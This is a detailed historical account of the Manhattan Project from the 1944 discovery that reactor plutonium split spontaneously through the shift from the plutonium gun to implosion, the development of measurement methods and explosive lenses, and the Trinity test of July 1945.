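Hoddeson and Westfall (2010), in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a history of wartime Los Alamos, describe three graduate students in a cabin in the spring of 1944, puzzling anxiously over an unexpected oscilloscope trace from a plutonium sample. *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project & Comparison to Today's ENDF Data* (Chadwick, 2021) reports that Segrè's samples of reactor plutonium were splitting at five times the rate the group expected.

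The group had spent two years learning how many things could imitate a fission, so it did not rely on one high count. It compared cyclotron plutonium with Clinton plutonium and found a significant difference. Fermi suggested that plutonium-240 might be the cause. The group tested this by exposing a sample to neutrons a second time. If a fault in the counters had caused the high rate, more neutrons would not have changed it. The re-irradiated sample gave a still higher count. According to the official history, these results were the first direct observation of the new isotope.

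They did not rule out every other possible cause. Reactors also make small amounts of plutonium-238 and of elements 95 and 96, and one of these might have been responsible for the spontaneous fission. *Further Investigation of Spontaneous Fission in Plutonium* took this up later, once plutonium from Hanford was available. Plutonium-240's share rises in proportion to the irradiation the plutonium has received, so if that isotope was the cause, the fission rate should rise in the same way. The paper concluded that plutonium-240 was almost entirely responsible and that the other candidates contributed nothing appreciable.

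The first Clinton samples must have contained very little plutonium-240. Nagamiya's figure of 18 to 20 per cent cannot be right for those samples, because that much plutonium-240 would have raised the spontaneous fission rate thousands of times over, and Segrè's group found a fivefold rise.

That small share was bad news for Hanford. Removing fuel from a reactor early meant processing a great deal of uranium for very little plutonium, so economical operation required heavy irradiation. The plutonium for the bomb would therefore contain a much larger share of plutonium-240 than the Clinton samples did. The physicists could extrapolate this from the samples before the first Hanford reactor had started.

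### April or summer?

The sources disagree about the dates. *The Origins of Blast Loaded Vessels* (2021), a history of the steel vessels Los Alamos designed to contain a failed test, says that the first reactor sample went there in April 1944. Nagamiya dates Segrè's report to the same month. *Technical Review to August 1944* has the first Clinton plutonium arriving in the summer, and its chapter on experimental physics puts the comparison with cyclotron plutonium in July.

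April is the better date for the sample and the first high counts. Even according to the official history, workable amounts of plutonium first appeared in March 1944, and people at the laboratory were gloomy about the plutonium gun in the spring as well as the summer. The laboratory must also have had reactor plutonium before July. Mark Chadwick describes a June experiment there that used 562 milligrams of plutonium, which is more than cyclotrons could have supplied and nearly 4,000 times as much as the 142 micrograms physicists had used for a similar measurement the summer before.

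The explanation became secure in July, after the group had compared the two kinds of plutonium, Fermi had made his suggestion, and the re-irradiated sample had given its higher count. The warning had come about three months before the laboratory gave up the plutonium gun, and the physicists spent those months checking whether it was real.

### What the new isotope did to the odds

The chance that a bomb escapes predetonation is e^(−*m*), where *m* is the average number of stray neutrons able to start a chain reaction during the dangerous interval. If the interval is divided into a large number *N* of equal slices, the chance of such a neutron in any one slice is about *m*/*N*, so the chance of none is about 1 − *m*/*N*. The slices are independent, so the chance of none in the whole interval is about (1 − *m*/*N*)^*N*, which approaches e^(−*m*) as *N* grows.

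The formula holds only if the neutrons appear independently and at a steady rate. Segrè's group checked this for spontaneous fission by recording the times of 141 fissions in uranium. The times followed the Poisson distribution, the pattern that independent random events produce.

The numbers in the table are illustrative and do not describe any real weapon. The last column shows the result when the same material comes together ten times as fast, which divides *m* by ten.

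| Expected stray neutrons, *m* | Chance that none appears | Chance if assembly is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90 per cent | 99 per cent |
| 0.5 | 61 per cent | 95 per cent |
| 5 | 0.7 per cent | 61 per cent |

Suppose that a gun bomb made of cyclotron plutonium had an *m* of 0.1. It would work about nine times in ten. If the fission rate rose fivefold, as it did in the Clinton samples, *m* would be 0.5, and the bomb would still work about six times in ten. Commanders might conceivably have accepted those odds in wartime. If heavier irradiation at Hanford then raised the rate another tenfold, *m* would be 5, and the bomb would work about once in 150 attempts. The Clinton measurement was alarming mainly because the physicists knew that heavier irradiation would raise the fission rate further.

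Faster assembly would reduce *m*, but to bring it from 5 back to 0.1, assembly would have to be fifty times as fast. Thin Man's designers could make the gun only slightly faster, and no gun could achieve a fiftyfold increase. According to the official history, the neutron background of plutonium from a reactor at full power would require speeds much greater than the gun could reach.

### Who saw it coming

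Jeremy Bernstein, a physicist and writer, argued that physicists had expected high rates of spontaneous fission, and that the surprise was how much plutonium-240 reactor plutonium contained. He made this point in *A bet, Little Boy, and spontaneous fission* (Bernstein 2007), a letter to *Physics Today* correcting an obituary of Owen Chamberlain, one of Segrè's students, that had treated the cosmic-ray and plutonium problems as one.

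Part of this is well supported. According to the anniversary article, several researchers suggested in 1943 that reactor plutonium might contain plutonium-240, that the isotope would probably split spontaneously, and that even one per cent of it could make predetonation much more likely. The article presents Segrè's move to Los Alamos as a response to the general question of spontaneous fission in plutonium. The official history describes the Clinton samples as confirming a fear that plutonium-240 might split readily.

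Histories often credit Glenn Seaborg, whose group had discovered plutonium, with the warning. The anniversary article does not name the researchers who gave it or quote any of their documents, so it is hard to judge how firm the warning was or who heard it. Seaborg would have been well placed to see the danger, since he was working out how to extract plutonium from reactor fuel. But knowing that an isotope might form and might split easily was not enough for the laboratory to decide whether to stop work on the gun. It also needed to know how much would form and how fast it would split.

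Bernstein's claim is weaker on the second of these. He compares plutonium-240 with uranium-238, which he says also has a high rate of spontaneous fission. Segrè's figure for uranium-238 is about seven fissions per kilogram per second, close to the limit of five that had seemed acceptable for plutonium in 1943. If plutonium-240 had split no faster than that, the gun could have tolerated almost any amount of it. A trace in the Clinton samples could cause trouble only if the rate was enormously higher, and nobody could measure the rate before they had some of the isotope. Bernstein cites Segrè's *Spontaneous Fission* (1952), but according to its abstract, that paper summarizes the experiments and the measured rates, which can't settle what people had expected beforehand.

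He is more convincing about the amount of plutonium-240. How much of it a reactor makes depends on how often plutonium-239 captures a neutron without splitting, and Los Alamos obtained its figure for that only in the early summer of 1944, after the first Clinton sample had arrived. Until late 1943 the physicists had little reason to think that such capture was common. So in 1943 people had already described the danger correctly, but they didn't know either of the numbers that mattered.

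Robert Wilson, who succeeded Bacher as head of physics research in 1944, judged the laboratory's knowledge much more harshly. Mark Chadwick quotes Wilson's recollections from the history that opens with Hoddeson and Westfall's chapter. He remembered his division realizing that the measurements contained mistakes, some "very large", and worrying most about the spontaneous fission results. Wilson called the measurements of how easily nuclei split and how many neutrons they release "a disgrace".

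He had grounds for complaint. In the autumn of 1943 Fermi lowered his figure for the number of neutrons released per fission of uranium-235 from 2.2 to 2.0. Everyone adopted it because it was Fermi's, and Oppenheimer told Groves that the change raised the amount of material needed for a bomb by 40 per cent. The true figure is about 2.4, so the change went the wrong way. The measured rate of spontaneous fission in uranium-235 had also been badly wrong until the group shielded its chambers from cosmic rays.

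But such errors do not explain why the laboratory learned about plutonium-240 late. Segrè's result for cyclotron plutonium was sound, and a perfect measurement of the same samples would have been just as reassuring. When reactor plutonium arrived, his group found the difference within weeks and had tested the explanation by July. Better physics could have produced the capture figure for plutonium earlier and made the 1943 warnings more pressing, but the laboratory would still have had to wait for a milligram sample from a reactor that started up only in November 1943.

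## The decision of July 1944 and the reorganization of Los Alamos

By July 1944 Los Alamos had a plutonium gun that fired reliably, but Segrè's measurements showed that plutonium from Hanford would be unfit for it. Jones (1985), in *Manhattan*, the Army's official history of the project, puts the expected neutron background at several hundred times the permissible level. With the first Hanford reactor less than three months from starting up, the project's leaders had to decide what kind of bomb, if any, could use its plutonium.

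### The options in July

They could not accept worse odds, as they might have if the background had stayed at the level of the first Clinton samples. If nine bombs in ten worked at the permissible level, a background only a hundred times higher would leave about one in 22,000 working.

A faster gun could not have brought the risk of predetonation back down either. It would have had to be at least a hundred times as fast, and Thin Man was already close to the limit of what its designers could build.

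In principle, the laboratory could have kept the gun method for plutonium by removing the plutonium-240, which Hawkins and colleagues call the only alternative to abandoning the method. According to Jones, the electromagnetic process that Oak Ridge used for uranium could have done this. But separation would have been harder than with uranium, because the two plutonium isotopes are closer in mass. Jones and Hawkins and colleagues all reject the idea because of the time it would have taken. Building another large separation plant would have delayed a plutonium bomb by many months and removed plutonium's main advantage, that it needed no isotope separation.

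Relying on uranium alone was a stronger option, since the uranium gun was the one bomb everybody expected to work. But Carr (2021), a historian at Los Alamos, explains in *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* that the gun used its material very inefficiently, and enriched uranium was so hard to make that a long wait would follow each bomb. Norman Ramsey, a physicist who worked on delivering the bombs, wrote in a laboratory memo that for some time there would be too few of them to have much military effect. Carr calls the weapon "little more than a one-off gimmick". That is harsh for the bomb dropped on Hiroshima, but Groves himself forecast that without implosion there would be one bomb by August 1945 and one or two more by the end of the year.

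Relying on Oak Ridge was risky too. Gosling reports that in mid-1944 the electromagnetic plant was having serious operational problems as it started up. A second plant, designed to separate uranium isotopes by passing uranium gas through a porous barrier, still lacked a suitable barrier. Hanford was short of the uranium slugs needed to fuel its reactors. But giving up plutonium would have made the project depend entirely on Oak Ridge and left Hanford with no wartime use.

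That left implosion, which Hawkins and colleagues call the "only real hope, and from current evidence a not very good one". They write that in July there was "not a single experimental result" that gave good reason to think a plutonium bomb possible at all. Jones is more positive and writes that implosion had made "giant strides" by then, though he agrees that nobody had shown it to be feasible. The two accounts can be reconciled, because the laboratory had made great progress in building test sites, casting explosives and measuring what happened inside an implosion, but the measurements were discouraging.

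Still, no engineering could make a gun fast enough or a separation plant ready in time, whereas implosion was fast enough in theory. It had failed only in practice, with experimental methods that were mostly less than a year old. The laboratory also had people, workshops and proving grounds that it could reassign to the problem. Its theorists had some reason for confidence too. In May a small experimental reactor called the Water Boiler had sustained its first chain reaction with almost exactly the amount of uranium they had predicted, although they admitted that such close agreement was partly luck.

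Even so, the laboratory looked for something to fall back on if implosion failed. That autumn it asked a new division-sized group under Fermi to re-examine a scheme, set aside in 1943, in which the chain reaction would help assemble the material. Hawkins and colleagues call this a slim possibility and say the laboratory pursued it because hope for implosion was so low.

### The meeting of 17 July

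Oppenheimer told Conant about the plutonium-240 problem in early July, and Conant called the project's leaders to a meeting at the Chicago laboratory on July 17. Jones lists the others present as Oppenheimer, Groves, Compton, Fermi, Charles Thomas and Kenneth Nichols, the Army engineer who ran the Manhattan District under Groves. Thomas, the research director of the chemical company Monsanto, had spent the past year as a go-between for the laboratories working on purification. They decided that predetonation made plutonium impractical for a gun weapon and that work on Thin Man should stop immediately.

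Tolman inspected the ordnance work for Groves and reported on 1 March that the laboratory was shifting its effort towards implosion, but that Oppenheimer was not yet ready to drop the plutonium gun, which looked almost certain to work. Keeping the gun was sensible at the time, because the laboratory had not yet measured any reactor plutonium. By July the gun had passed its firing tests, and the case against it rested on a measurement that Segrè's group had spent about three months checking.

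On 20 July Oppenheimer told the laboratory's new administrative board that "all possible priority should be given to the implosion program". Carr, who quotes the minutes, adds that Oppenheimer also told the board to leave nothing essential to the uranium gun undone. The laboratory was to put most of its effort into implosion, even though it might not work and the gun probably would.

Los Alamos was pessimistic about implosion too. In July the committee that supervised Groves approved the purchase of a huge steel vessel, later known as Jumbo, meant to save the plutonium if a test failed. Kenneth Bainbridge, the physicist who directed the test a year later, recalled that Jumbo marked "the lowest point in the Laboratory's hopes" for implosion.

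### New divisions

Oppenheimer took implosion away from Parsons's Ordnance Division and divided it between two new divisions. Bacher led G Division, named for "gadget", the laboratory's word for the bomb, and Kistiakowsky led X Division, for explosives. The Department of Energy's *The Manhattan Project, An Interactive History* dates the reorganization to July, while both Carr and Hawkins et al. give 14 August. Oppenheimer set the new priority in July, and the divisions formally came into being in August.

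Kistiakowsky's division had to develop the explosive parts of the bomb and set up a system for producing them. It also took over the test methods that already worked, such as flash photography and X-ray pictures of small spheres. Bacher's division received the newer, unproved ways of observing an implosion and the job of designing the bomb's core. He brought several groups from experimental physics and gained others from ordnance. The rest of experimental physics became the Research Division under Wilson, which now made nuclear measurements mainly to help Bacher's division predict how an implosion bomb would behave.

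Bethe, a theoretical physicist from Cornell University, continued to lead the Theoretical Division, whose work changed even though its formal structure hardly did. His staff drew up a plan that attached theoretical groups to particular experimental groups. The theorists attended those groups' meetings and answered their questions, which addressed the gap between theorists and experimenters that had opened by the spring.

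Parsons kept the Ordnance Division, which no longer included the implosion research. He was responsible for the uranium gun, the fuses, the final design of the weapon and its delivery by aircraft, and he became one of two associate directors of the laboratory. The other was Fermi, who moved from Chicago in September and oversaw nuclear physics and theory.

These jobs overlapped, and Hawkins and colleagues say that the planners accepted this because the problem was complex and urgent. Bacher and Kistiakowsky were working on two parts of one device and had to share buildings, equipment and sometimes people. If Parsons's engineers wanted to simplify a part for manufacture, they had to ask both men whether the simpler part would still work. Implosion had depended on a few groups within one division when the laboratory was organized around gun-type weapons, but now its needs determined the work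 of nearly everyone else. On the day the new divisions began, neither the explosive nor the mechanical parts of the bomb had an approved design.

Stopping Thin Man freed a number of chemists and physicists, and the implosion groups quickly absorbed them but still needed many more. Bacher and two colleagues went recruiting at the project's other sites and brought back scientists from Chicago and Oak Ridge and technically trained soldiers from Oak Ridge and New York. By May 1945 the laboratory had 2,231 staff. Of these, 1,109 were civilians and 1,055 were soldiers in the Special Engineer Detachment, an Army unit for men with technical skills. The divisions under Bacher, Kistiakowsky and Parsons, together with the machine shops, had more than half of the staff, while the Research and Theoretical Divisions stayed small.

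Housing limited this growth, and machinists were especially hard to keep. The laboratory housed new machinists in dormitories without their families, and of 219 men it recruited in November and December 1944, a third had left by January. These losses mattered because implosion research depended on parts that few machinists had made before and that the shops usually made singly or in small lots.

### The uranium gun continues

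Work on the uranium gun was already going well. The ordnance staff had ordered three uranium guns from the Navy in March 1944, within days of receiving the plutonium gun's first barrels. Jones explains that the specifications for uranium had turned out to be much less demanding than the designers expected, so they could settle the design early. The uranium gun could be slower and shorter than Thin Man, and it fitted into a single bomb bay of a B-29.

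The work on Thin Man therefore left the ordnance staff with a proving ground, tested propellants and experience with a more demanding gun. After August 1944 one group in Parsons's division ran the whole gun programme, relying on other divisions for nuclear data and the uranium parts. Los Alamos also considered using uranium-235 in an implosion bomb, because each bomb would need less of the scarce material. If implosion failed, all the uranium-235 would go into gun-type bombs.

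### What the change did for the chemists

Von Neumann had argued in 1943 that implosion would ease the demand for purity, and the July decision let the laboratory act on his argument. The bomb now had to cope with the neutrons from plutonium-240 in any case, and impurities would add few more. For example, if plutonium-240 supplied 300 neutrons for every one from impurities at the old limit, allowing ten times as much impurity would raise the total from 301 to 310, an increase of about three per cent.

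The purity requirement was relaxed only after the chemists had nearly met the old standard, but the change still helped. Hawkins and colleagues write that it was enough to guarantee success in plutonium metallurgy and allowed the laboratory to simplify some techniques. Chemists also stopped refining the extremely sensitive methods they had needed to detect traces of light elements, and turned to setting up production. Their earlier work gave them a margin of safety, but the decision saved much less labour than it would have in 1943.

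After the nuclear limits on plutonium's purity were relaxed, Cyril Smith, who was in charge of metallurgy, warned Joseph Kennedy, the head of the chemistry and metallurgy division, that the metal still had to meet purity limits. In a memo of 4 August 1944, quoted in *The Taming of Plutonium* (Martz, Freibert and Clark, 2021), Smith predicted that metallurgy would require stricter limits than the bomb's nuclear performance now did. Plutonium changes its crystal structure, and with it its density, at several temperatures, and small amounts of certain impurities can markedly alter its properties. The metallurgists had to find a form of the metal that would keep its shape. By October their discussion of the memo had grown into a survey of possible alloys.

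Plutonium was also dangerous to handle. In August 1944 a small chemical explosion threw several milligrams of it into a chemist's face, and the laboratory began research on tests for overexposure. According to Hawkins and colleagues, poisoning was the main difficulty in moving from research to production. Relaxing the purity standard did not reduce this danger.

### The timetable of 7 August

Three weeks after the Chicago meeting, Groves gave Marshall a new schedule. The Department of Energy describes it as a revision of estimates that Vannevar Bush, the head of the government's wartime research office, had given Roosevelt in 1943. In February 1944, the committee that supervised Groves had also told Roosevelt there was "a chance, and a fair one" of a first bomb in the late autumn of 1944, if a process that used very little material proved feasible. The committee almost certainly meant implosion,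 and Jones quotes the forecast in his account of the decision to expand implosion work. The table compares that forecast with the two cases in Groves's schedule, using Jones's figures.

| Forecast | Condition | First bombs | Later bombs |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1944, to Roosevelt | Implosion proves feasible | One in late autumn 1944 | No figure |
| August 1944, to Marshall | Implosion experiments succeed | Five to eleven, March to June 1945 | Twenty to forty more by the end of 1945 |
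| August 1944, to Marshall | Only the gun method works | One by 1 August 1945 | One or two more by the end of 1945 |

According to the Department of Energy, the implosion bombs, which were to be small weapons using either uranium or plutonium, were expected in the second quarter of 1945. By Jones's dates, the first bomb would be about four months late if implosion worked and about eight months late if it did not.

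Both histories attribute the revision to the loss of the plutonium gun. That cannot be the full explanation, because the February forecast already depended on implosion, and Los Alamos had spent the months since then discovering how unevenly its test spheres collapsed. Implosion's own slow progress must have caused some of the delay. The loss of the gun mattered more because it removed the fallback. Until July, the project could have expected to put Hanford's plutonium into guns if implosion failed. After that, it could expect 25 to 51 bombs by the end of 1945 if implosion worked, and two or three if it didn't.

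The delay also made Japan the likely target, since Marshall and Groves agreed that Germany might well surrender by the summer of 1945. According to Jones, many people doubted that the bomb would be ready in time for use even against Japan. Gosling judges that only the most optimistic people in the project would have predicted, as Groves did, a useful bomb by 1 August 1945. The uranium gun kept to that date, but Groves (1945) reported in *Atomic Fission Bombs* that by April 1945 scientific difficulties had ended the hope of an implosion bomb in the late spring.

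## How implosion was made to work, August 1944 to July 1945

When Groves gave Marshall his timetable in August 1944, nobody at Los Alamos could make a metal sphere shrink evenly, and this remained the central difficulty. If one part of the sphere moves inward faster than the rest, the explosive deforms the metal instead of compressing it, and the plutonium may never become dense enough for a powerful explosion.

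The physicists could not watch an implosion directly to see what went wrong. The metal sphere was opaque and surrounded by a large explosive charge. It collapsed in a tiny fraction of a second, and the explosion destroyed it and any instrument nearby. Plutonium was also too scarce for these experiments, so the staff imploded other metals. They could find out how those spheres moved and how dense they became, but they had to calculate how a plutonium core would behave under the same compression.

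### Measuring a collapse that nobody could see

Bacher's division developed several methods of measurement at once. Most of them were unproven, and each gave only part of the picture.

The magnetic method was the furthest advanced in August 1944. Metal moving in a magnetic field disturbs it, and the group used the size of the disturbance to work out how fast the outer surface of the sphere was collapsing. From this it could also estimate the average compression. According to Hawkins and colleagues, the main problem was false signals from the detonators and from static charge. After learning to remove these, the group could pick out shock waves reflected from the core, and it showed that the surface moved faster when the explosive was set off at more points. This was the only method that worked on a complete sphere at full size.

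The magnetic method measured only the outside of the sphere. To learn how fast the metal moved at different depths, another group placed wires at known distances in its path and recorded when the metal touched each one. Work on this electric method began in August 1944 and produced its first successful results in early October. By early 1945 the group had reliable figures for flat plates and then moved on to partial spheres. Theorists could check their predictions directly against these measurements. The group also measured the speed of jets and checked whether lenses, the specially shaped explosive charges the laboratory was developing, behaved consistently.

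The physicists could not determine how dense the metal became from its speed alone, so they also used radioactive lanthanum, which they called RaLa. They put this strong gamma-ray source at the centre of a metal sphere and measured how many rays came out as the sphere collapsed, since denser metal absorbs more of them. The first test took place on 14 October 1944 in Bayo Canyon, with observers in sealed army tanks because nobody knew how badly the explosion would contaminate the area. The contamination was low enough that the laboratory built permanent shelters there in November. The first results were erratic because the group was still setting off the explosive with branching lengths of explosive cord, which did not detonate it at all points at the same moment.

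Because this work moved so fast, a series of accidents and equipment failures exposed the chemists who prepared the lanthanum to too much radiation. The problem lasted about six months, until the laboratory perfected a remotely controlled system.

The betatron, a machine that accelerates electrons to produce very penetrating rays, offered a second way to measure density. The laboratory obtained one from the University of Illinois. Neddermeyer studied how to record its rays in a cloud chamber, a device in which charged particles leave visible tracks. The staff set off each test between two blast-proof buildings, with the betatron in one and the chamber in the other. They finished the site around the beginning of 1945 and began systematically studying implosions with lenses in April.

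The first betatron results were unexpectedly irregular, but they showed that the metal was being squeezed by roughly the predicted amount. By June the results were consistent enough for the theorists to correct some of the constants in their calculations. When the staff took betatron and magnetic records of the same tests, they found that differences in the explosive might account for much of the remaining variation. With only one method, they would have found it harder to tell whether the variation came from the implosions or the instruments.

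X-rays had already given useful pictures of small spheres. Bacher's division now tried to record the X-rays with electronic counters, without knowing whether this would work. The group had a test site by early autumn and made its first combined X-ray and magnetic record in late January 1945. But the laboratory turned away from the counters when it became clear that repeated betatron exposures would provide much the same information. The betatron group did adopt the technique for taking magnetic records at the same time as X-ray ones. Other X-ray teams photographed the waves inside the explosive, which helped with lens design.

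### Calculating the implosion

The measurements were most useful when the theorists had a prediction to compare them with. In *Trinity by the Numbers*, a history of computing at wartime Los Alamos, Lewis (2021) explains that the theorists could not solve many of their equations exactly and had too little bomb material to find the answers by experiment. They therefore relied on approximate calculations, simplified enough to finish in time.

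At first, people did this work with desk calculators. The original group had about a dozen volunteers, many married to scientists, and later recruits came from nearby towns and other states. Mary Frankel, their first supervisor, turned the physicists' problems into written instructions. Most jobs took between part of a day and a few days. Lewis argues that histories neglect this group because those who wrote the first accounts were interested mainly in machines. The human computers did calculations for the whole laboratory throughout the war, while the punched-card machines were used almost entirely for one problem.

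That problem was implosion. In September 1944 Stanley Frankel, Mary's husband, and Eldred Nelson took charge of a new group for the IBM machines. They had worked together on calculations for the bomb since 1942. The operators start with the state of the sphere at one moment, calculate how the pressure will move each part of it over a very short interval, and use the result as the starting point for the next. The steps are simple, but there are far too many to do comfortably by hand.

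By August 1944 the theorists almost completely understood what would happen if a single, perfectly even wave reached the sphere. By April 1945 their calculations also included the effects of heat on the collapse, which lowered the bomb's predicted efficiency by less than they had feared. They proved that small irregularities in a flat wave would die away, but they could make only rough estimates of whether the same would happen in a wave converging on a centre.

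Experimental results still differed from the theoretical predictions in the last months before the test. Both the lanthanum and the betatron measurements gave somewhat lower densities than calculated, and the shock waves were slower than expected. The metal moved at the predicted speed according to the electric method, but more slowly according to the magnetic one. The theorists reviewed their assumptions and the possible experimental errors, and lowered their predictions a little. Hawkins and colleagues report that the change made no great difference to the bomb's expected performance. That was partly a matter of judgement, because the measurements also differed from one another.

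### The first lenses

In the autumn of 1944, hope for implosion was still low. Kistiakowsky's division was working on the two faults seen the previous winter: detonation waves that collided in the explosive, and starting points that did not go off at the same time.

Explosive lenses addressed the first of these faults. A lens is an explosive charge designed so that the wave leaving it curves inward, much as a glass lens bends spreading light into a converging beam. A set of lenses around a sphere could therefore produce nearly a single wave converging on the centre. Kistiakowsky's division fired its first lens test in November 1944. Early results showed that the idea could work if all the lenses went off at almost the same moment. Hawkins and colleagues write that there was "as yet no sure path to success", but the laboratory now knew which directions were promising.

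The lenses also made the theorists' calculations more useful, because a real implosion would now be much more like the smooth one they had assumed. The laboratory could design a bomb without first working out everything that happened when separate waves collided.

The lenses would not help unless the explosive was set off at every point at the same time. Bacher's division worked on electric detonators to replace the branching cord. The staff developed a satisfactory electrical supply and switch, but then found that commercial detonators went off at slightly different times and sometimes failed. The laboratory began making its own, and these became its main supply. By the spring of 1945 the group was overseeing the preparation of thousands of detonators for experiments, and by the end of May it had settled the specifications for the combat detonators.

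### Freezing the design in early 1945

At the end of February 1945, Groves came to Los Alamos for a conference on the schedule. Those present decided that the laboratory had to freeze its programme to test a bomb in July. All further implosion work would go into a design with lenses and an initiator, a device that releases neutrons at the right moment to start the chain reaction.

The conference took place only three months after the first lens test. The laboratory did not yet have the moulds for casting full-size lenses, and nobody had shown that an initiator would work. The conference chose the most promising approach and gave up developing others as backups.

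By the time of the freeze, the laboratory had also given up on a uranium implosion bomb. Better data and calculations showed that it would be considerably less efficient than a plutonium one, and it would have depended on implosion working. The laboratory decided to use its uranium only in the gun-type bomb. This meant fewer bombs, but it protected the one weapon that almost everybody expected to work.

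The choice of core was also conservative. The theoretical physicist Robert Christy worked out a design with a nearly solid sphere of plutonium. Calculations showed that a hollow sphere would use the material more efficiently, but a solid one was simpler and had much less empty space for jets to shoot into. The laboratory accepted the lower efficiency because the bomb would be less sensitive to an uneven squeeze. Christy's name became attached to the whole device. *The Origins of Blast Loaded Vessels* describes the reorganization of 1944 as if Oppenheimer had already based the implosion programme on this design, which is too early, because the bomb had no approved design in August 1944.

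On 1 March Oppenheimer's staff set up a committee to keep the work on schedule. Its members called it the Cowpuncher Committee, because its job was to "ride herd on" the implosion programme. Samuel Allison, who had directed the Chicago laboratory, chaired it, and the members included Bacher, Kistiakowsky and Parsons. Another member, Hartley Rowe, the chief engineer of the United Fruit Company, had come to Los Alamos in November to help turn experimental models into something factories could produce. The committee met often and reported twice a month on every group's progress, the work in the shops and the state of orders.

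### Late moulds and a shorter time for testing

The lens moulds caused the most trouble. The outside firms that first took on the work could not do it, so the laboratory's machinists changed the design, worked out how to make the moulds, and sent people to teach the firms. The schedule called for full-size moulds by 2 April, but the laboratory did not have them until May.

The machine shops were already under strain. On 18 January a fire destroyed part of the roof of one of the two main shops and damaged the heat-treating equipment, which was out of use until the end of March. The laboratory estimated that it lost no more than a week to the fire, because the other shop took on some of the work and some machines were running within two days. By the end of June the two shops had 446 men working in two shifts.

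By the spring, so many orders had the highest priority rating that it no longer meant much. In May the procurement office split it into three levels. Staff could use the new top level only if a missing item would seriously set back the whole laboratory, and it allowed them to send a cargo plane anywhere in the United States to collect the item. Oppenheimer also found that the purchasing offices in Los Angeles, New York and Chicago had hired no additional buyers since January 1944, although the number of orders had grown greatly.

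Large quantities of plutonium began to arrive from Hanford in April. Early in July the group that recovered plutonium from waste handled too much of it, and tests showed that four people had absorbed more than the laboratory considered safe.

Other parts of the programme kept closer to schedule. The laboratory accepted on 27 April that an initiator was feasible, although the group responsible could fully test one only in a real bomb. By 12 June the staff had tested two full-size plutonium hemispheres to see how they multiplied neutrons. But the late moulds had delayed the lens tests, and the committee made up much of this delay by shortening the time for the final engineering tests.

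### Why implosion needed a full test

The laboratory never planned a full test of the uranium gun. Without setting off a bomb, the staff could fire the gun, measure how uranium multiplied neutrons, and bring the finished pieces close to the critical point. These checks covered nearly everything that had to happen in the weapon. Carr writes that the odds of a malfunction were "astronomically small", and Hawkins and colleagues judge that the untested gun was more certain to work than the tested implosion design. A test would also have used up the uranium for the only gun bomb Groves expected to have by August.

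Implosion could not be divided up so neatly. No one could hold plutonium at the density it would reach inside the bomb and measure how it behaved. Even after perfect experiments on other metals, theorists would still have to calculate the explosion's efficiency, and only a nuclear test could check the whole calculation.

Bainbridge, who directed the test, gave two reasons for holding it. The step from experiments and theory to a working bomb was enormous. And if the first bomb failed over Japan, the United States would lose the advantage of surprise and might hand the enemy a large amount of usable plutonium.

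A failed test in New Mexico might also have scattered the plutonium, so the staff planned to put the device inside Jumbo, the steel vessel ordered in July 1944. Jumbo weighed 214 tons, and a successful explosion would probably vaporize it.

In March 1945, before the vessel had arrived, the laboratory abandoned this plan and every other scheme for recovering the plutonium. Carr notes that plutonium output and confidence in implosion were both rising by then. The laboratory was now prepared to lose its plutonium if the test failed, because Hanford could supply more. The vessel would also have interfered with measurements of the explosion, which were the main purpose of the test. Workers hung the empty vessel from a tower about 800 yards from the device.

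Bainbridge insisted on a rehearsal. On 7 May his staff blew up about 100 tons of ordinary explosive near the site, with some radioactive material from Hanford threaded through it to show how the cloud would spread. A stray electrical signal set off the explosive a quarter of a second early and ruined some of the measurements. The staff learned of this problem before the real test, calibrated their instruments, and found that they needed more vehicles, better roads and more telephone lines.

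### The last check and the bets

On 14 July, two days before the test, the physicist Edward Creutz set off a copy of the device without plutonium at Los Alamos. Carr describes this as the first attempt to assess a full-scale implosion. The February schedule had called for a full-scale test by the magnetic method before 1 May.

Even then, there were not enough good explosive castings for both devices. Kistiakowsky spent most of a night repairing faulty ones with a dental drill, because he didn't want to ask anyone else to do a job that nobody had tried before.

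The first results from Creutz's test suggested that the implosion would be too weak for the bomb to work. Bethe went over the data within hours and concluded that the desert test would probably succeed. The false alarm shook the staff, and there was no time to repeat the experiment. Kistiakowsky tried to reassure Oppenheimer by betting him a month's salary against ten dollars that the implosion would work.

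In June the theorists had predicted an explosion equal to between 5,000 and 13,000 tons of TNT. They had left out the effect of radiation on the explosion because they could not calculate it reliably, although they knew it might make the bomb much more powerful. The scientists ran a betting pool on the result. Norman Ramsey chose zero, Oppenheimer 300 tons and Bethe 8,000. Edward Teller, who had spent much of the war on the idea of a hydrogen bomb, chose 45,000. Fermi jokingly offered bets on whether the test would destroy the world. Bethe and the physicist Emil Konopinski had already shown that the explosion could not set the atmosphere on fire.

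### The Trinity test

Oppenheimer had named the test Trinity. Groves scheduled it for 16 July because President Truman was about to meet Stalin at Potsdam in Germany and needed to know whether the United States had a working bomb. Better weather was forecast for a few days later, but Groves would not postpone the test.

The device was due to go off at four in the morning, when few people nearby would be awake to see it. It rained that night, and rain could have brought dangerous amounts of radioactive debris down on a small area. Bainbridge and the others in charge waited for the storm to pass, although this made it more likely that people would see the explosion. The Army had 144 soldiers ready to evacuate civilians but did not use them. Some people lived close enough that safety guidelines adopted after the war would have required their evacuation.

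The device exploded at 5:29 a.m. Fermi dropped small pieces of paper as the blast wave reached him, about 40 seconds later, and estimated from how far they moved that the explosion was equal to 10,000 tons of TNT. The first chemical analysis of the debris gave about 18,000 tons. The US government's official figure is 21,000 tons, and a 2021 reassessment by Los Alamos raised it to 24,800 tons, give or take 2,000. All of these estimates except Fermi's were well above the theorists' range.

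The physicist Isidor Rabi won the pool with 18,000 tons, the only number left when he arrived. Oppenheimer's brother Frank, who was with him in the control bunker, remembered that "nobody knew it was going to work". After the blast had passed, Kistiakowsky slapped Oppenheimer on the back and asked for his ten dollars.

### Dates promised and dates reached

The table compares the forecasts that the project's leaders gave in 1944 with the schedule of February 1945 and with what happened.

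| Forecast or schedule | Goal | Date promised | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1944 | First implosion bomb | Late autumn 1944 | Tested 16 July 1945 |
| August 1944 | Five to eleven implosion bombs | March to June 1945 | Two exploded by 9 August 1945 |
| August 1944 | First uranium gun bomb | 1 August 1945 | Dropped 6 August 1945 |
| February 1945 | Full-size lens moulds | 2 April 1945 | May 1945 |
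| February 1945 | Full-size implosion without plutonium | 1 May 1945 | 14 July 1945 |
| February 1945 | Test of the bomb | 20 July 1945 | 16 July 1945 |

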